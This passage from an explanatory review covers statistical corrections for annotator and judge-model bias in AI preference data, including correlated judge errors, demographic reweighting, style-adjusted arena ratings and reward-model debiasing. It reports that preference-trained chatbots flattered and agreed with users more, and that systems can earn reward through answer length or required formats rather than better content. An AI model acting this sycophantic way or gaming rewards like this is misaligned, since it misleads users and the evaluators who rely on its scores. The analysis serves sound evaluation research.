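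REALM reached 64.8 per cent in the same test, even though the labels alone better fit the opposite explanation, that the two annotators who agree are reliable and the third is not. It probably succeeded because the language model already tended towards the right answers before training. The result was also fragile. In a version with one label per item, accuracy was 65.7 per cent when the reliability estimates adjusted quickly and 41.9 per cent when they adjusted five times more slowly. A language model's prior knowledge also doesn't help against a misconception that the model and the annotators picked up from the same culture.

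More checking doesn't correct the labels if the checkers share the annotator's bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe an annotator who picks the longer of two responses, and judges who approve the choice because they also prefer length. Suppose such labels are right 80 per cent of the time, and judges approve a right label 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. After three approvals in a row, the label is 99.7 per cent likely to be right. But if the judges' preference for length makes them approve wrong labels 90 per cent of the time too, the label is still only 80 per cent likely to be right. A method that assumes the judges are independent gives 99.7 per cent in both cases.

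Yang and colleagues prove that, when such a bias persists, this kind of updating can lead to arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label. Their method continues to consider both explanations and can request a fresh label or an arbitrator instead of another approval. In simulations where repeated checks were unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately.

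*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for how much averaging can achieve. If *k* people estimate the same quantity,

expected squared error of their average = *b*² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V* / *k*

where *b* is the bias they share, *V* is the variance of their individual errors around it, and γ is the correlation between those errors. Take a bias of 5 points on a 100-point scale, individual errors with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.1. The typical error is 20.6 points with one annotator and 10.0 with ten, but it never falls below 8.1, however many annotators the developers hire. Only the last term shrinks as the pool grows.

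The correlation between judge models' errors is much higher than 0.1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 MNLI items and compared their labels with the majority label from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, Dawid–Skene on 70.7 per cent and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. At least 80 per cent of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. Many items are therefore ambiguous, and some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. But even on the 179 clearer items, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

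Another approach is to model what the judges share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and other shared influences, such as a preference for long answers, and separates them statistically. This reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8 per cent across 12 benchmarks. By default, however, the version for continuous scores treats the strongest shared influence as quality. If that influence is a preference for long answers, the method will label it as quality and may discard true quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify which influence is quality, but this works only if the human raters don't share the judges' preference.

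### Models that keep annotators apart

For questions of taste, developers can keep each annotator's labels separate instead of merging them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would respond. A developer then chooses the make-up of a "jury", perhaps with equal numbers of men and women, and the system combines the jurors' predicted responses. This makes the choice of whose judgement counts explicit, and anyone can change it without collecting new labels.

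Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave each annotator a learned set of numbers that shifts the model's prediction towards that person's labelling habits. Accuracy at predicting an individual's label rose from about 63 to as much as 70 per cent for emotions, and from about 54 to 58 per cent for which of two texts is funnier. For hate speech the gain was only about one percentage point. All the annotators in the test had also supplied training labels. The model has no learned numbers for a new person, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details are a poor replacement.

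A model can also write differently for each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The table shows how they rated three of them, out of 100, relative to the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. (For some participants, the version with a written profile used a larger Llama model.)

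| Version | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM preferences together | +4.3 |
| The same, with learned settings for each person | +5.8 |
| Given a written profile of the person | −3.6 |

Learning individual tastes improved on pooled training by only 1.5 points. The original dataset has about 46 ratings per participant, so more data might have shown a larger benefit. The profiles seem to have done badly mainly because they led to shorter replies.

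Training on people's preferences also gave them more of what they rate highly, whether or not it is good for them. Both trained versions flattered and agreed with users more than the others did, according to a language model that graded the conversations. Each extra point of this behaviour on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.3 points higher, after adjusting for length. A model that accurately predicts each annotator's judgements will also predict their mistakes, so it can't correct them on questions of fact.

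### Reweighting groups to match the population

If developers know which groups their annotators belong to, they can change how much each group counts. Suppose 80 per cent of a pool comes from one group, whose members prefer response A to response B 60 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent come from a group that prefers A 35 per cent of the time. The pool as a whole prefers A:

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55 per cent

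If the two groups are equally large in the target population, the right figure is

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 35 = 47.5 per cent

and B wins. To get this result from the existing labels, the developers divide each group's share of the population by its share of the pool. Every vote from the larger group then counts as 0.625 and every vote from the smaller group as 2.5.

The correction makes the result noisier, because half of it depends on a fifth of the annotators. With 100 people judging once each, the 47.5 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too large to tell which response the population prefers. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 2,200 annotators.

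Asking the same 100 people to judge many similar pairs has limited benefit, because people in the same group differ so much. If individuals' preference for A varies with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the margin stays near 5 points however many pairs each person judges. Weighting amplifies the tastes of the 20 people who happened to be hired from the smaller group, and another 20 could give the opposite result. Weighting also works only if those 20 resemble the rest of their group. If they all do crowdwork and most of the group doesn't, the weights can't correct for that difference.

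Measured benefits of weighting have been small. Sana and colleagues' weighted model barely beat their unweighted one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimated national opinion by having language models write several viewpoints for each demographic group and combining the groups. Weighting the groups by their share of the population usually gave slightly worse estimates than counting every group equally. With Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the distance from real survey answers was 0.275 with population weights and 0.268 with equal weights, where 0 is a perfect match.

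Wu and colleagues found that the estimates were less accurate for groups with larger weights, so population weighting relied most on the worst estimates. This shows that correct population shares are little use if the estimate for each group is poor. The weights were also rough, since the team multiplied the shares for age, religion and other traits as if they were unrelated. The opinions came from models, so the result doesn't show that weighting human annotators' opinions is a mistake.

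### Adjusting a score for style

When people vote between two responses, analysts can estimate how much of each win to attribute to style. They add style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* measures how the two responses differ in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on voters' choices. The remaining scores compare the models as if their responses had the same style.

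In October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues used this method in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents had each trained the same base model to be a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that named a winner. After adjusting for length, list items, headers and bold text, the team estimated that, if the models were otherwise equal, an answer with one standard deviation more list items than its rival would win about 57 per cent of the time, and an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54 per cent.

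The adjustment narrowed the spread of the ten ratings from 365 points to 208. NVIDIA's own version of the model had led the best chatbot by 21 points, but after the adjustment the two were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The correlation between a chatbot's typical answer length and its rating only fell from 0.78 to 0.72. This is a correlation between rankings, so it hardly changes when the ratings move closer together but stay in nearly the same order.

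The method estimates the value of length mostly by comparing votes on the same chatbots when their answers differ in length by more or less than usual. It then subtracts that value from the ratings of chatbots that write longer answers on average. Any further advantage that long-winded chatbots tend to have stays in their ratings, and the votes aren't enough to tell whether it reflects real quality or a taste for length.

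More than a fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated chatbot, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had fewer than 150 characters, and many of those were probably incomplete. Adjusting for length raised the chatbot's rating by 91 points, some of which may have compensated for missing content. After the agent received the votes and trained the chatbot further, the median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or word fragments), and the adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below. Unless the adjustment removed the whole effect of length, some of that gain is a reward for longer answers rather than better content.

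The estimates were also unstable. Between the two rounds of voting, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. A chatbot's adjusted rating therefore depends partly on which round the coefficients come from. Matched rewrites give a more reliable estimate of the effect of style alone. Where a score depends on a reference text instead of votes, paraphrasing the reference serves a similar purpose.

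### Leaving out related judges

If judge models favour related models, the simplest remedy is to stop them from scoring those models. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tried this with a panel of judges from several companies, dropping any judge made by the same company as the model being scored. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, most of the models they compared had scores that were far apart, and a shift of that size could change which model ranks first when scores are close.

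Dropping judges can also introduce a bias, because different models are then scored by different panels. Suppose one of three judges scores every model 0.1 lower than the other two do. A model from that judge's company is scored only by the other two, so it gains 0.033 on its rivals, which is twice the largest shift in the study. Analysts should therefore adjust for each judge's severity before dropping any judges.

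A company's name doesn't reliably show which models are related. In the preference leakage experiments, student models that had learned indirectly from a judge's answers kept most of their advantage with that judge. Several agents in RSI Arena trained on public preference data such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so a chatbot with no connection to OpenAI can inherit GPT-4's preferences. Developers would need to know where a model's training data came from to exclude related judges, and that information is seldom public.

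Apartsin and Aperstein also weight judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel, much as Dawid–Skene does. The weighting still worked with six judges that answered at random, but when they added five judges that shared a systematic error to four good ones, the ranking was reversed. They argue that using judges from different companies prevents this, because such judges are unlikely to share a bias. Kohli's results count against that. Models from different companies shared nearly as many errors as models from the same company, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven companies was worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine judges was worth.

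### Repairing a reward model

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how often nine public reward models agreed with the choices of different groups in PRISM. For each trait, they took the gap between a model's highest and lowest agreement rates across groups. The gaps ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. The religion gap is partly inflated because it compares the extremes of ten groups, some of them very small, whose rates would differ by chance alone.

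To repair two of the models, the researchers had language models answer controversial questions from the viewpoint of different groups. They then trained each reward model to give such answers equal scores, by minimising

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two rewards)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

where λ sets how strongly the training protects what the model already knows.

| | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
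|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups | 5.9 → 3.4 points | 5.5 → 3.1 points |
| Accuracy on ordinary chat | 94.4% → 88.8% | 91.6% → 81.8% |
| Accuracy on difficult chat | 40.8% → 37.8% | 84.9% → 73.9% |
| Accuracy on safety | 49.9% → 45.4% | 92.7% → 87.5% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 76.4% → 71.1% | 94.5% → 86.1% |

The repair removed over 40 per cent of the gap but lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3 to 11 points. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 8 points, so developers who train a system with this model will more often reward it for worse answers. That makes the loss more serious than the slight compromise Li and colleagues call it.

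Some of the narrowing of the gap may come from the loss of accuracy, because a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the models had served badly, which suggests a real improvement, but they give no figures for individual groups. They also tried several values of λ and reported the best result on the test data, so the benefit on new questions could be smaller.

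Equal scores reflect one idea of fairness, in which the reward model is neutral between viewpoints. A representative model would instead favour the views that more of the target population holds. Neutrality is wrong when the viewpoints differ on a fact. If one answer to a question about vaccines contains a false claim, training the model to give it the same score as an accurate answer adds an error.

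### Replacing preferences with a check

For some tasks, developers can drop the annotators' preferences and reward only answers that pass a check. A program can compare a mathematics solution to the known answer, run code against tests, or check whether a reply has the three paragraphs the user asked for. In RSI Arena, the GLM-5.3 agent generated answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and trained on the correct ones, and the MiMo-V2.6-Pro agent used code to check 5,553 instruction-following examples. The study compared whole training recipes, so it does not estimate how much these steps added.

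A check stops confident wording from earning credit for a wrong answer. But a system can still copy errors in the answer key, and the required format is itself a style feature. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, required a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. One chatbot in RSI Arena omitted that line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If the same rule were used as a reward, a system would learn the format before it learned any science.

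Programs cannot fully check the answers to most of what people ask. Of the questions in RSI Arena that a language model could sort by type, 12 per cent were about mathematics, 8 per cent were coding tasks and 8 per cent were reasoning puzzles. Requests for analysis, explanation, advice and writing made up 52 per cent. A program can check parts of those answers, such as a date in an explanation, but not whether the advice was wise or the explanation clear.

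Training only on what a program can check may also move a system away from what people want. The chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten in the human vote, partly because it often used up its allowance on reasoning and then had to rush its answer. Developers therefore usually need annotators' preferences for work that a program can't check, so the annotators' tastes influence training again.

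### Choosing and combining corrections

| Correction | Errors of fact | Unrepresentative taste | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weighting | Fixes scattered errors, but not those most annotators share | Can make it worse | Who gave each label, and for Dawid–Skene several labels per item |
| Separate predictions for each annotator | No | Yes, once someone chooses whose predictions count | Many labels from each person |
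| Reweighting groups | No | Only differences between the chosen groups | Annotators' groups, the population's make-up and enough people in each group |
| Style adjustment | Only where style hid the error from voters | Only for the features measured | The text of both responses and every vote |
| Leaving out related judges | Only errors shared within a model family | Only a judge's taste for its relatives | Which models learned from which |
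| Equalising rewards | No, and it can add errors | Makes the model neutral, not representative | Pairs of responses labelled by group |
| Checkable rewards | Yes, if the check is right | No | A tested program or answer key |

Combining corrections can backfire. Suppose, in the 80/20 example, a developer runs Dawid–Skene on many such comparisons before reweighting the groups, and the method infers that A is the right answer each time. Members of the smaller group choose A only 35 per cent of the time, so the method estimates their accuracy at 35 per cent and gives their votes a weight of ln(0.35/0.65), or about −0.6. Each vote they cast for B then counts in favour of A. Reweighting the groups afterwards can't restore their preference, because the merged labels no longer contain it.

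Developers can prevent this by separating questions of fact from questions of taste before merging labels, and applying reliability weights only to the questions of fact. They still need to catch careless annotators on questions of taste. Attention checks with an obvious answer, such as one that includes a response on the wrong subject, can catch them without penalising anyone for an unusual preference. In RSI Arena's first round, voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks.
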